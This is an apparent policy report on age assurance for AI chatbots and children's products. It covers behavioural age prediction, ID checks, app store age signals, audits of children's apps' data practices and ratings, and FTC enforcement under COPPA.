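A service can also estimate age from what a user does. Most users don't have to do anything extra and nobody is excluded at the start, so this method suits a service with millions of existing accounts. ChatGPT is the most prominent AI product to use it. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company began applying the method to ChatGPT's consumer plans in January. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, based on how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave.

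ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay, risky challenges and similar material if OpenAI judges that a user is a minor, is unsure, or has too little information to tell. An adult who gets the restricted version can restore full access by taking a selfie through Persona, an identity-checking company.

OpenAI says it is still improving the model's accuracy, but its announcement gives no figures for missed minors or wrongly flagged adults. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether this system is better than a face scan. The rule for doubtful cases is sensible, but its effect depends on how often OpenAI considers itself unsure. A company could treat a user as an adult at 55% confidence or require 95%, and the higher threshold would protect far more minors.

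The selfie check can also make errors. Suppose the system correctly restricts 88,000 minors, 30,000 of them ask for a selfie check, and the check wrongly passes 3% of those. Then 900 minors return to the adult version, now with apparent proof that they are adults. A good face check would pass few fourteen-year-olds but more seventeen-year-olds.

In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025), a former head of youth policy at Meta, argues that ChatGPT relies on age prediction more than most platforms do. Other platforms use it as a backup to payment checks or app store controls, while in ChatGPT it is the "first line of defense". She also says that prediction reduces users' privacy because it analyses their behaviour. A company that collects less of this information will probably miss more minors. Google has tested a similar system in the US that uses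 search history, YouTube viewing and the age of the account.

Inferring a user's age from their behaviour is unreliable in some predictable cases. A new account has no history to draw on. A teacher who spends her evenings on homework questions may look like a pupil, and a teenager who uses a parent's account will look partly like the parent. An account shared by a family has no single correct age.

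### Checking an identity document

In the strictest method, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and usually takes a live selfie. Software reads the birth date, looks for signs of forgery and compares the selfie with the document's photo. The product can then store only whether the user is a minor and discard the rest. The age is exact if the document is genuine and belongs to the user, so errors come from forged or borrowed documents and from mistakes in matching faces.

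A document check, unlike age estimation, involves recognising a person. Hanaoka and colleagues stress that age estimation needs one picture and no name, while face recognition compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person. A document check therefore links a name, a face and a birth date to an account in which the user may have discussed their health or family.

Deleting the documents quickly would limit the damage from a breach, but the Age Assurance Technology Trial found that some suppliers kept data unnecessarily, apparently in case regulators later asked for it. Some were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age, according to Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible*.

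Document checks exclude adults who have no suitable document or don't want to give one to a chatbot company. They are also better at proving that someone is an adult than that someone is a minor, because a user who doesn't upload a document could be a minor or one of these adults.

Many services therefore save the document check for people who fail an easier one, so most adults never show a document. *Part F* of the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which covers combined methods, examines how such a sequence can reduce errors. But the sequence corrects only errors that someone contests. Adults who are wrongly flagged as minors will complain and move on to the next check, while a minor who
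 passes the first check has every reason to keep quiet.

### A million users

The results of an age check depend as much on the share of minors among a product's users as on the check's accuracy. In an illustrative chat app with 1,000,000 users, 10% are minors, and the age check misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. Of the 100,000 minors, 12,000 stay in the adult version and 88,000 go to the restricted one. The check also sends 45,000 of the 900,000 adults to the restricted version, so 66% of that version's 133,000 users are minors.

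The next table compares this with the same app using three algorithms NIST measured, with the pass mark at 25. Each algorithm's share of minors missed is the simple average of its results for ages 14, 15, 16 and 17. The adult rates are those given earlier.

| Age check | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Minors as a share of flagged users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rates | 12,000 | 45,000 | 66% |
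| Regula | about 1,000 | 113,400 | 47% |
| Yoti (third entry) | about 3,300 | 82,800 | 54% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | about 38,700 | 43,200 | 59% |

Regula's algorithm protects minors best by a wide margin, but more than half of the people it flags are adults. A company that judged algorithms by the share of flagged users who are minors would prefer Hangzhuo AIlu's, which leaves almost forty times as many minors in the adult version of the product. Every supplier's algorithm would do worse in real use, because NIST used good photographs of people who weren't trying to deceive the software.

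If only 1% of the app's users were minors, the invented rates would flag 8,800 minors and 49,500 adults, so minors would make up 15% of flagged users. The check would be just as accurate as before, but the company would get far more complaints for each minor it protected. *Age Matters* (Nirmani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which examined reviews of 70 popular Android apps, found that strict or faulty age checks were a recurring complaint.

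Deployers often don't know what share of their users are minors, and those who assume it is tiny may be wrong. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% were regular users. An app that offers companionship to adults is therefore likely to attract teenagers too.

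A deployer with a decent restricted version can flag users as minors on much weaker evidence than one that can only close accounts, because adults flagged by mistake lose less. In ChatGPT, a flagged adult can still get help with a tax form and loses mainly explicit or violent material. Anthropic has no version of Claude for teenagers. It announced in December 2025 that it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*. An adult flagged by mistake would lose the whole service, which gives Anthropic a reason to flag only fairly clear cases and so miss more minors.

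### Age checks required by law

The UK and Australia legally require many services to check users' ages. Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required sites with pornography, or material that encourages self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from it. Ofcom, the regulator, doesn't accept a typed birth date. Since December 2025, Australia has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts.

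Under the British rule, a site that wants to admit only adults can accept anyone whose face is estimated to be at least 25 and check documents for everyone else. The Australian rule requires platforms to separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, but face estimates help least at those ages and fewer people have identity documents. Platforms can also use years of data on users' behaviour and friendships, which a new chat app lacks.

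Both rules are hard to evaluate from the numbers that companies and regulators tend to publish. The number of accounts that platforms close is little help in estimating how many minors remain, because nobody has a reliable count of how many there were before. Some of the closed accounts may also be duplicates, abandoned, or owned by adults. Traffic to a pornography site may fall because children stopped visiting, because adults refused the age check, or because both groups disguised their location or moved to sites that ignore the law. A better measure would be to ask a representative sample of minors, before and after each rule takes effect, what they can access.

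### Age signals from phones and app stores

Apple and Google already hold a birth date for many phone users, often one that a parent entered when setting up a child's account. Both companies let an app request the user's age range, such as 13 to 15, so the app doesn't need a face scan, an ID document or an exact birth date. For a small deployer this may be the biggest recent change, because it costs little to use and makes Apple or Google responsible for collecting the evidence of age.

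Claude's mobile app uses age signals from app stores. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that new laws in certain US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share the result with app developers. If the store identifies someone as under 18, the app blocks them from creating an account or signing in. Anthropic can't correct a mistake, so a wrongly blocked adult has to contact Apple or Google. An adult whose account is still in a family group may have to ask a parent.

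An app store's age signal is only as accurate as the age recorded for the account. A parent who sets up a ten-year-old's phone has little reason to lie, so the age they enter is more reliable than one the child enters. But a teenager using an old adult account or a hand-me-down tablet may appear to be an adult. App store signals also don't help when the user opens the same chatbot in a web browser.

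California's AB 1043 will make such signals routine from January 2027. As passed in 2025, the law requires operating system makers to ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device, and to tell apps which of four brackets the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. It doesn't require proof. App developers must request the signal when a user downloads and opens the app, and the law treats a developer that receives it as knowing the user's age range.

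That last provision could matter more than the signal's accuracy. Today a deployer can benefit from not asking users' ages, because not knowing helps it argue that a privacy law or a provider's rules for minors don't apply. Under AB 1043, the maker of a general chat app would receive an age bracket for each user and would find it hard to keep saying that it serves only adults.

### What a small deployer gets from its provider

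Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a way to tell deployers through its API which users are minors, although both companies now work on the question for their own products. OpenAI introduced age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans. Anthropic's updated terms on age and identity checks, which took effect in July 2026, cover consumer accounts but not its Developer Platform, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* (2026).

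OpenAI's age prediction would be hard to extend to apps that other companies build on its API. The prediction relies on the history of a ChatGPT account, which someone using another company's homework app may not have. Through the API, OpenAI sees only the text of requests and perhaps a code for each user. Guessing age from the text alone would be difficult, because a few questions about fractions could come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher. If OpenAI linked the app's users to their ChatGPT accounts, it would be telling one company about people's behaviour on another company's service, and many of those people would be minors.

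Letting deployers declare an age range for each user, not only for a whole product, would avoid these problems. A phone's age signal would then pass from the app store to the deployer and on to the model, so a thirteen-year-old using a study app would be treated the same as one using ChatGPT. Deployers can already approximate this by putting the user's age range in the system prompt.

Otherwise the deployer has to buy a check from a specialist or build one. If it buys one, another company handles minors' faces or documents, and the deployer has to choose among suppliers whose quality, NIST's results suggest, varies widely. Building a behavioural model takes a large set of users whose true ages the company already knows, which a start-up doesn't have. Deployers also have a commercial reason to do less. Rauh and colleagues note that the number of active AI companion apps grew from 16 in 2022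 to 337 in July 2025, so adults and teenagers who dislike one app's age check have plenty of others to try.

A small general-purpose app could reasonably use the phone's age signal where one exists, put users of unknown age in a restricted version, and offer a face or document check to those who want the full version. This would still miss teenagers using an adult's phone, but it would cost little, and most people would not have to provide new data.

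### Toys need a different answer

The maker of a talking bear for four-year-olds has almost none of these problems, because the bear is designed for children. The company can apply the strictest protections to everyone. Treating an adult as a child does no harm, because the protections don't remove anything the adult bought the bear for. The company therefore doesn't need to scan users' faces to estimate their ages.

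The toymaker needs to know roughly how old the child is. The simplest source is the parent, who can enter the child's age during set-up and has good reason to enter it correctly. But two sisters aged four and eleven may share the toy, and an age entered years ago may be out of date. The safest default is the youngest age listed on the box, which a parent can then raise.

A phone's age signal could mislead a toymaker. Many connected toys come with an app that a parent installs, so the app store would correctly report that the phone's user is an adult. If the toymaker's software passed that signal to the model as the age of the person talking to the toy, the model would treat a four-year-old as an adult.

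## What audits of children's apps show about rules passed down to developers

AI providers publish almost nothing on how well deployers follow their rules about minors, but researchers have studied a similar arrangement in children's phone apps in detail. Most makers of these apps use SDKs, which are packages of ready-made code from other companies that show adverts or count users, and distribute their apps through a store. SDK makers and stores have long passed child-protection duties down to app developers by contract, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do with deployers.

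The SDK makers' contracts also resemble the AI providers' policies. Some SDK makers barred developers from using their code in children's apps, as Google does with the Gemini API. MoPub, an advertising network, told developers not to register if any of their apps were aimed at children under 13. Other SDK makers accepted children's apps but expected the developer to switch on a protective setting. Google Play let developers into its family section if they declared that their apps, including any outside code, complied with COPPA.

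### How an audit tests an app

In 2018 Reyes and colleagues published the first large audit that ran children's apps and recorded what they sent. The procedure had four steps.

1. The researchers installed each app on a phone whose operating system they had modified to log every request for protected information, such as the phone's location.
2. A program called the Monkey tapped and swiped at random for ten minutes, standing in for a child.
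3. A second program intercepted everything the phone sent over the internet, including most encrypted messages.
4. Software searched that traffic for details the researchers already knew, such as the phone's serial number, coordinates and email address. It also looked for disguised versions, because some SDKs scrambled the data before sending it.

With eight phones, they could test about 1,000 apps a day.

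The random tapping also helped show whether an app had asked for consent. If random taps can make an app send a location, no parent has verifiably agreed to it, and a child could trigger it too. Of the apps that sent personal information, 87% had at least one version that did so before anyone touched the screen.

The method misses some violations. On 401 apps that a person also explored, the Monkey missed 39% of the screens the person found. It rarely reports a transmission that did not happen, because a serial number in the traffic proves that the phone sent it. It is harder to tell whether sending it was illegal, because COPPA allows some uses of persistent identifiers without a parent's consent, such as showing adverts based on the app's subject rather than the child's past behaviour. Reyes and colleagues therefore wrote of "potential" violations.

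### Broken promises in 2018

The audit covered 5,855 popular free Android apps. Their developers had all joined Google's family programme, Designed for Families, and so had declared that they complied with COPPA. About 57% of the apps were potentially violating it, though the problems varied widely in seriousness. Just under 5% of the apps sent a location or contact details without consent, the clearest breach, while 40% sent an identifier or other sensitive information without standard encryption.

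About 19% of the apps sent identifiers or other personal data to SDK makers whose own terms ruled out children's apps. Some of those terms were vague. ironSource, the most common of these SDKs, wrote that its services were "not directed to children" under 13 and that children should not use them. A hurried developer might not read that as a ban. MoPub explicitly banned children's apps, but 148 of them used it. Crashlytics, a crash-reporting SDK owned by Google, was in 300 children's apps, although its terms also banned them.

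The SDK makers could have found many of these apps themselves, because the data they received included the apps' names. An AI provider could find similar apps from their system prompts.

Developers also left protective settings unused. Facebook's SDK let them mark an app as a children's app, which was meant to turn off behavioural advertising. Of the 1,280 apps with the SDK, 75 consistently sent the child marker, 342 sent the opposite marker, and 836 sent none. The games studio Libii set it correctly in one princess game and incorrectly in another, which looks more like carelessness than intent. But developers also had a financial reason not to check the setting carefully, since behavioural advertising pays better.

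Outside certification didn't seem to improve compliance. COPPA lets approved organisations certify apps under a "safe harbor" scheme, and Reyes and colleagues found 237 certified apps. About 10% of them sent location or contact details without consent, double the rate in the main sample. The comparison is fragile because one certifier, TRUSTe, had approved 10 of the 24 offending apps. Without TRUSTe's apps the rate falls to between 6% and 7%, still no better than the rate for uncertified apps.

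### Apps "not directed at children"

Several companies replied that COPPA didn't cover their apps. *Our children's apps aren't directed at children*, a blog post on AppCensus, the site where the researchers publish their results, collects and answers these replies.

Tiny Lab Productions, which made Fun Kid Racing, said its apps were "directed for families" because adults and teenagers played them too. But its website advertised a "racing game for kids" with levels designed specifically for children. The language app Duolingo described itself as a general-audience service. Miniclip's privacy policy said its services were not specifically aimed at children, although it had three games in the family programme and appeared to belong to a safe harbor scheme.

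AppCensus answered that every developer in the programme had chosen to be there. To get an app into Google's family section, the developer had to tick a box and confirm a list of conditions. The FTC also treats a service as child-directed if children are one of its audiences, even if they are not the main one. This reply is convincing for a cartoon racing game. Duolingo has a better case that most of its users are older, but it had still asked Google to show its app to families.

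These developers gave Google one answer, which brought them customers, and gave the public another, which would have spared them legal duties.

### What developers thought the store was checking

The 2018 audit recorded what apps did but not why. In *Developers Say the Darnedest Things*, Alomar and Egelman (2022) asked developers why. They surveyed 50 organisations that made children's apps and 77 people who worked on such apps, and interviewed 27 people. They also tested the participants' apps, so they could compare the answers with what the apps did.

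Four in five of the organisations believed that all their apps complied with COPPA. Of those that were certain their apps sent no data to other companies, a quarter were wrong. Sixty per cent thought they needed a parent's consent before collecting data from children, but the researchers found no verifiable way of obtaining it in any of the organisations' apps. A few apps asked users to enter a birth year or solve a simple sum, which many children could do.

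Many developers relied on Google to tell them if something was wrong. One argued that an app that broke the rules wouldn't be in the store, so "I am not liable because Google is checking." Others said they submitted an app, waited to see if Google rejected it, and fixed whatever problems Google named. This is an understandable way for a two-person studio to work, but it fails if Google checks only some of its rules. For example, Google did not check for verifiable consent, and many developers had never heard of the requirement.

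Most of the 27 developers interviewed had at least one SDK set up wrongly for children, and most of them seemed not to know that the relevant settings existed. One had expected the SDK to handle this "automatically". Only 5% of the 77 participants said they checked the settings by looking at their apps' network traffic. Some worked under contract and installed whatever SDKs the client or publisher named.

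The developers were significantly more worried about losing their place on Google Play than about being investigated by regulators, which 68 per cent thought was unlikely. That worry didn't always lead to safer apps. One developer, whose app Google had removed, said "it was easier to change the target audience to 13 and above". Another received a rejection that didn't say which SDK was at fault, so they removed SDKs one at a time and resubmitted the app after each removal.

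Fewer than 3% of the people and organisations invited to the surveys replied. Those who did were probably more interested in privacy than average, so developers as a whole may know less than these figures suggest. To check the survey's reliability, Alomar and Egelman asked about "FLIRPPA", a privacy law they had made up, and 18 of the 77 individuals claimed some familiarity with it.

AI deployers have even less information than app developers about whether they are following the rules. A toymaker might assume its toy has been approved because its account with the AI provider is still open, even if nobody has reviewed the toy.

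### The same kind of test in 2023

By 2023 Google had replaced its optional family programme with rules for every app aimed at children. Developers had to state their target audience and publish a "data safety label" listing what data the app collected. They could not collect a child's precise location or the phone's advertising identifier, a resettable code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. Apps mainly for children could contain only advertising SDKs on Google's list, in recent enough versions and with the child settings switched on.

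To see whether this had worked, Alomar, Reardon and colleagues tested 7,377 children's apps from 3,390 developers between February and July 2023 (*The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance*, 2025). They used much the same method as the 2018 audit, and the results were far better.

| Measure | 2018 audit | 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the advertising identifier | 59% | 8.8% |
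| Apps that sent location coordinates | 3% | 0.1% |
| Apps that sent some personal data unencrypted | 40% | under 1% |
| Apps that sent the owner's email address | 107 of 5,855 | 1 of 7,377 |
| Apps using the Unity advertising SDK with its child setting correct | 16.5% | 61% |

The 8.8% counts only the latest version of each app. It also excludes transmissions in which Google's own system software sent the identifier and the app's name to a Google analytics address. Alomar and colleagues recorded these for about 9% of the apps. Even if no app were in both groups, the total would be about 18%, less than a third of the 2018 figure.

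### Settings and labels that were still wrong

SDKs caused most of the remaining problems. Developers' use of the child setting varied widely between companies. Among apps that contacted ironSource, 94% had set it correctly, compared with 82% for Vungle, 65% for InMobi and 61% for Unity. ironSource required developers to say on its website whether their app was for children, while Vungle's setting was optional. The requirement probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because AdColony reached 93% with a mixture of settings. The figure for Google's advertising service, AdMob, was only 37.5%, but this may matter less than it seems, because AdMob can partly work out from the store's records that an app is for children.

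A correct setting didn't always stop an app from sending the advertising identifier to ad companies. No app that used the Vungle or Chartboost setting correctly sent those companies the identifier. But 26 apps that were marked as covered by COPPA in AdColony's settings sent it the identifier anyway, because only a different AdColony setting blocked it. A developer could therefore follow the instructions for one setting and still break Google's rule. Other developers set contradictory values, marking 72 apps as both for children and not for children.

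Bans had become more effective by 2023 but still did not stop every app. Facebook's SDK was in more than a fifth of the apps in 2018, and its advertising SDK was in 24 apps in 2023. Another 49 apps sent the identifier to AppLovin, whose terms forbade use in apps made mainly for children.

The labels were much worse than the data flows. Of the 657 apps whose latest version still sent the advertising identifier, location or similar data, 61% had a missing or inaccurate label. Some developers had stated that their app collected no data. Ten per cent of the apps that displayed Google's badge, which let developers advertise a commitment to its family rules, still sent the advertising identifier to addresses other than Google's analytics address.

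Fifty-three developers answered a follow-up survey. Three-quarters knew that SDKs had privacy settings, but only 55% used them in any of their apps, and 64% found them difficult. Sixty per cent filled in the label without using any tool to see what their app sent. One wrote, "Sometimes we know the answer, sometimes we choose at random," and explained that they then waited for Google's decision. The survey was small and few of the invited developers responded, but its results are consistent with the errors that the tests found.

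### Which of Google's changes could explain the fall?

The list of approved SDKs is one plausible cause. It let developers look up an SDK instead of judging how an advertising company uses data, a judgement few small studios could make. The near-disappearance of Facebook's advertising SDK fits this explanation. But the companies on the list certify themselves, and Alomar and colleagues concluded that Google did not seem to test their SDKs thoroughly before listing them.

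A technical restriction is a less likely cause. On Android 13 and later, apps designed for those versions must declare a permission to read the advertising identifier. The researchers tested on Android 12, which has no such permission, to find out whether developers had set up their SDKs properly. The restriction therefore couldn't have blocked the identifier in these tests, though it may have prompted some developers to think about the identifier. Only a fifth of the apps were designed for Android 13 or later, and 42% of those declared the permission, even though Google forbids children's apps to collect the identifier.

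The threat of removal from the store probably gave developers much of their reason to follow the other rules. Developers had already said they feared removal, and Google was sending them warnings with deadlines. Between the two rounds of testing, only a few months apart, 172 apps released new versions that no longer sent the advertising identifier. These cases are good evidence that developers can fix the problem quickly, but they don't show that a warning from Google prompted each fix.

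### What a before-and-after comparison can't prove

Nobody tested a group of similar apps that Google's rules didn't cover, so other changes over the same years could explain part of the fall. New privacy laws took effect in Europe and California, regulators brought cases against app makers and advertising companies, and the 2018 audit embarrassed many developers. SDK makers also rewrote their products, and if an advertising company stops collecting an identifier, thousands of apps improve without their developers doing anything. Comparing the apps with children's apps on the iPhone, or with Android apps for adults, would help separate these causes.

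The two samples also differ, because the 2018 audit covered only apps in Google's family programme, while the 2023 tests added apps whose titles or descriptions mentioned children. Alomar and colleagues therefore call the comparison "slightly confounded". This problem seems minor, because the fall is still large among the 3,684 apps with the family badge. Nineteen per cent of them sent the advertising identifier, even counting what went to Google's analytics address, compared with 59% in 2018.

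Audit results can improve because apps disappear from the sample. The number of tested apps without a label fell from 2,189 in the first round of 2023 to 499 in the second, mainly because at least 1,500 of the unlabelled apps weren't tested again. Only 177 of the apps tested in both rounds had added a label. Most of the missing apps were left out because the researchers could no longer install them. Google had begun to block apps designed for old versions of Android from newer phones, and other apps had left the store or started charging. Removing neglected apps does protect children who would have downloaded them, but it doesn't show that the apps' developers learned to follow the rules.

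Despite these gaps, Google's rules probably caused much of the improvement. The practices that declined most were ones Google had specifically banned and could detect, while the labels, which depend on developers' own descriptions of their apps, were still unreliable.

### Age ratings that developers give their own apps

The content an app shows a child is closer to what a chatbot says to one. On Google Play, the developer fills in a questionnaire about violence, sex, gambling and similar content, and an automatic system turns the answers into age ratings for different countries. According to *On the conformance of Android applications with children's data protection regulations* (2023), Google's staff review a rating if users report the app. Apple also starts from a developer's questionnaire but says that people review each app before publication.

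Developers misstate or omit even simple facts. A developer knows, for example, whether its game has loot boxes, which are purchases with random rewards. *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) examined how games disclosed them. Of the 100 Google Play games with loot boxes in that research, 71 lacked the required label, according to *Lawyer claims lack of compliance by game makers for labels on games* (2023).

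Professional raters also disagree. The American and European rating boards introduced loot-box labels with almost identical criteria, yet more than 60% of the games that one board labelled did not get the label from the other, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Study*. Much of this may be because the boards did not label older games retroactively. The Sims FreePlay is a clearer example of differing judgement. In Australia, it was rated R18+ on Android, for simulated gambling and in-game purchases, and 15+ on Apple's store, for sexual content, alcohol and other themes.

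Researchers have tried to automate this kind of audit, with much weaker results than for data flows. In *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications*, Denipitiyage, Silva and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of five Australian ratings a game had, using its description, icon and screenshots. The model agreed with the developer's rating only 53% of the time. Some of the disagreements arose because the developer had chosen the wrong rating. The researchers hoped to find these errors, but the errors also meant that they had no fully reliable ratings to train the model on.

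The researchers then checked by hand 350 games that the model had rated at least two levels higher than the developer had. They judged that 62 (about 18%) were probably rated too low, including gambling and shooting games rated suitable for everyone. The other 82% were mostly false alarms or cases they couldn't settle, so the model is useful for choosing which games a person should review but not for deciding who broke the rules. They also found that nine apps with Google's "Teacher Approved" badge, which teachers and other specialists award, seemed unsuitable for children.

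A newer model did somewhat better on a narrower task. In *QwenSafe*, Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2026) looked for undeclared content such as violence or drug references in 981 apps from Apple's store and flagged 9.4% of them. However, the model found only about half of the content developers had declared, so it would probably miss much of what they had not declared. It was also given only screenshots and descriptions, so it could miss content that a child would see only while using the app.

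Regulators and app stores can still act on such imperfect evidence. *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!* (2023) found that about a fifth of apps had inconsistent ratings across countries, and it found other problems in children's apps. After Google was shown these findings, it tightened the requirements for its family category and began to rely more on ratings by teachers and specialists and less on developers' own claims.

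### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

These findings about app developers probably apply to AI deployers too. Many deployers are small firms that build on technology they can't inspect, earn more by moving quickly, and have little reason to read a provider's guidelines closely. The app studies suggest that they will often overlook optional safeguards and assume a practice is allowed if the provider doesn't object. That strengthens the case for having the provider turn on protections itself once a deployer declares that its product is for children.

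The same kind of audit can check whether deployers meet their duties on data. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026) already compares the privacy policies of Android mental health apps that use AI providers with the apps' observed behaviour. An advertising SDK usually sends data straight from the phone to the advertising company, where an auditor can see it. But a chat app often sends the child's message to the deployer's own server, which then calls the model. The auditor can't see that call, and so may not learn which provider received the child's words or what system prompt went with them. The provider would have to check the call itself.

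Conversation is much harder to audit than network traffic. A ten-minute run can prove that an app sent a serial number, but someone has to judge whether a remark about medicine was helpful or dangerous to a seven-year-old, and careful people will sometimes disagree, as they do about games. Replies also vary, so one good session proves little. To be 95% confident that a toy gives a seriously unsuitable reply less than once in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 replies in a row without one (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). At 60 replies an hour, that is 50 hours with a single toy.

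Data audits needed judgement too, about whether an app was aimed at children and whether an advertiser's use of an identifier was lawful. Some failures in conversation take very little judgement to spot. Almost any reviewer would reject a sexually explicit reply from a teddy bear, and the results of the automated audit of OpenAI's custom GPTs closely matched human labels. A provider could start with a fixed set of clear failures, test every children's product for them each time the model changes, and leave the doubtful answers to people who know about children.

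AI providers also have less power over deployers than Google has over Android developers. A developer removed from Google Play loses most of its customers, and it can't replace the store as easily as FoloToy replaced OpenAI's model. AI providers are more like the SDK makers in the app studies, whose bans did little until the store enforced its own rules. Google and Apple can already keep an AI phone app out of their stores, whichever model it runs on. They could also refuse a talking toy's set-up app, even when the toymaker sells the toy only on its own website.

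## What enforcement of children's privacy law shows about delegated duties

A company that delegates a duty by contract can still be legally responsible for it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought several such cases under COPPA, the US children's privacy law, involving companies that include a classroom platform, a toymaker, a film studio and two advertising businesses. All of these cases settled, so most of the facts are the FTC's allegations, and no court has ruled on its legal arguments. The cases are still good evidence of whom the FTC holds responsible when several companies helped collect a child's data.

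### Edmodo's clause for teachers

Edmodo let teachers set up virtual classrooms for discussions and quizzes. The company estimated that about 600,000 children under 13 used it in 2020, according to the FTC, and some users were in kindergarten. Edmodo collected children's names, email addresses and persistent identifiers, which it used to show adverts in the free version. COPPA required parental consent for this, and Edmodo left teachers to get it.

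The clause was at the bottom of the second page of the terms of service, which teachers did not have to open before signing up. It made schools and teachers "solely responsible for complying with COPPA" and required them to get written consent from every parent. It also mentioned a sample permission slip and a page with more information, but linked to neither.

In May 2023 the FTC charged Edmodo, not the schools, with violating COPPA. It also alleged, for the first time, that making schools comply on a company's behalf was an unfair practice in itself. The order bars Edmodo from using schools as go-betweens for parental consent and requires it to delete any models or algorithms it developed from data collected without proper consent.

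The law allows a school to authorise data collection on parents' behalf if the company first explains what it collects and then uses the data only for education. Edmodo could have relied on schools in this way, but it met neither condition. Even a teacher who found the clause and tried to follow it could not have done so properly, because she would have had to describe data practices that Edmodo had not disclosed to her.

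OpenAI's clause on judging the model's output uses the same words, "solely responsible". A toymaker has less excuse than a teacher because it chose to build a product for children, but it faces a similar practical difficulty if the provider hasn't told it how the model behaves in long conversations.

### A robot toy and someone else's code

The Chinese company Apitor sells robot toys for children aged 6 to 14, who program them with a free phone app. On Android, the app worked only if the user turned on location sharing. Apitor had included an SDK called JPush, which sent the child's precise location to its developer's servers. The developer could use the data for any purpose, including advertising.

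The FTC charged Apitor in September 2025 even though another company had collected the data through its JPush SDK. Because Apitor ran the service, the FTC did not have to show that Apitor knew what JPush was doing. Apitor could have found out fairly easily. In its advice to other businesses, the FTC pointed out that Apitor claimed in its privacy policy to comply with COPPA, while the SDK provider mentioned location tracking in its own policy. Under the settlement, Apitor must ensure that any third-party software it uses complies with the law.

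A toymaker that sends children's words to an AI provider is in much the same position, and the FTC would probably pursue it first if consent were missing. The FTC advises businesses to read their suppliers' privacy policies and to understand how the SDKs work. Reading the policies is easier, but it isn't enough, because an app can still send identifiers when an SDK's COPPA setting is on, as some did in the 2023 tests.

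### Advertising companies that asked and then ignored the answer

Outside companies can avoid liability under COPPA if they lack actual knowledge that a service is for children, but the FTC has not readily accepted a simple denial.

InMobi, an advertising company based in Singapore, promised that it did not collect data from children's apps. In 2016 the FTC alleged that its software had tracked locations in thousands of such apps, with hundreds of millions of users. According to the law firm ZwillGen, InMobi's registration form asked developers whether their apps were "directed to children under 13 years of age", and the company collected the data even when they answered yes. InMobi had to delete what it had collected from children and accept an independent audit every two years for 20 years.

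OpenX runs an exchange where advertisers bid for space in apps and on websites. It boasted that a person reviewed every site and app, according to MediaPost's *FTC: OpenX Collected Personal Info From Kids*. In 2021 the FTC alleged that OpenX had reviewed hundreds of apps with descriptions such as "for toddlers" or "preschool learning" without flagging them as children's apps. Data from the apps' users went to other companies, which used it to target adverts. OpenX now has to re-review apps periodically, ban the child-directed ones and keep a record of them.

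The OpenX order, with its repeated reviews and list of banned apps, would be a reasonable template for an AI provider that bans children's products, as Google does.

Both cases also give companies a reason not to ask whether an app is for children. The FTC used the answers on InMobi's form and the findings of OpenX's reviewers as evidence of what each company knew. A network that had never asked would have been harder to charge. Egelman (2023), in *Informing Future Privacy Enforcement by Examining 20+ Years of COPPA*, argues that the law should also cover "constructive" knowledge, meaning what a company should have known from the information it had. Under that test, the app names that SDK makers received in the 2018 audit could have counted against them.

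The same incentive applies to AI providers. A customer who answers yes to Anthropic's sign-up question about minors gives the company knowledge that competitors who don't ask can say they lack. It is unclear whether that knowledge would make Anthropic liable under COPPA, and none of these cases settles the question. The FTC says COPPA covers outside companies when they knowingly collect data directly from the users of a children's service. An advertising SDK does this, but an AI provider often receives the child's words from the deployer's server and could argue that it collects nothing directly.

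### Who labels the videos?

In 2019 Google and its subsidiary YouTube agreed to pay $170 million, of which $136 million went to the FTC and $34 million to New York. YouTube called itself a general-audience site, yet it had told the toy company Mattel that it was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11". Some channel owners had said that their videos were for children. YouTube's rating system had identified others as children's videos, and its staff had reviewed children's videos by hand for the YouTube Kids app. YouTube still showed targeted adverts on these channels and told one advertising company that it had no users under 13.

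The settlement required YouTube to build a system that lets channel owners mark their content as made for children. Andrew Smith, then head of consumer protection at the FTC, said that at trial the agency would have had to prove actual knowledge for "every single channel", as IAPP's *FTC touts historic YouTube settlement as 'game changer' for COPPA enforcement* reports. A label largely removes this difficulty, because a channel owner who marks a video as made for children has told YouTube so in writing.

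YouTube also promised software to detect children's videos that their owners had not labelled, though the settlement did not require it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. When a video carries the children's label, YouTube turns off personalised adverts and comments, so the uploader only has to answer one question and doesn't need to configure anything else.

Disney repeatedly mislabelled children's videos on YouTube. It set labels for whole channels and left many children's videos, including some with material from Frozen and Toy Story, on channels marked as not made for kids. In mid-2020 YouTube told Disney that it had corrected the labels on more than 300 of these videos, but Disney kept labelling by channel. The FTC charged Disney in September 2025, although YouTube had collected the viewers' data, and Disney agreed to pay $10 million. Disney had received a share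 of the advertising revenue, so careful labelling could have cost it money.

The FTC says a federal judge has since approved the order. Disney must review its YouTube videos individually for ten years. It may stop earlier if YouTube introduces a way to tell viewers' ages and Disney uses it, according to a statement by the FTC's three commissioners (Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador, 2025). The job would then pass from Disney, which knows what is in the videos, to YouTube, which knows something about the viewers. That might not work well for a four-year-old who watches Frozen clips on her mother's account.

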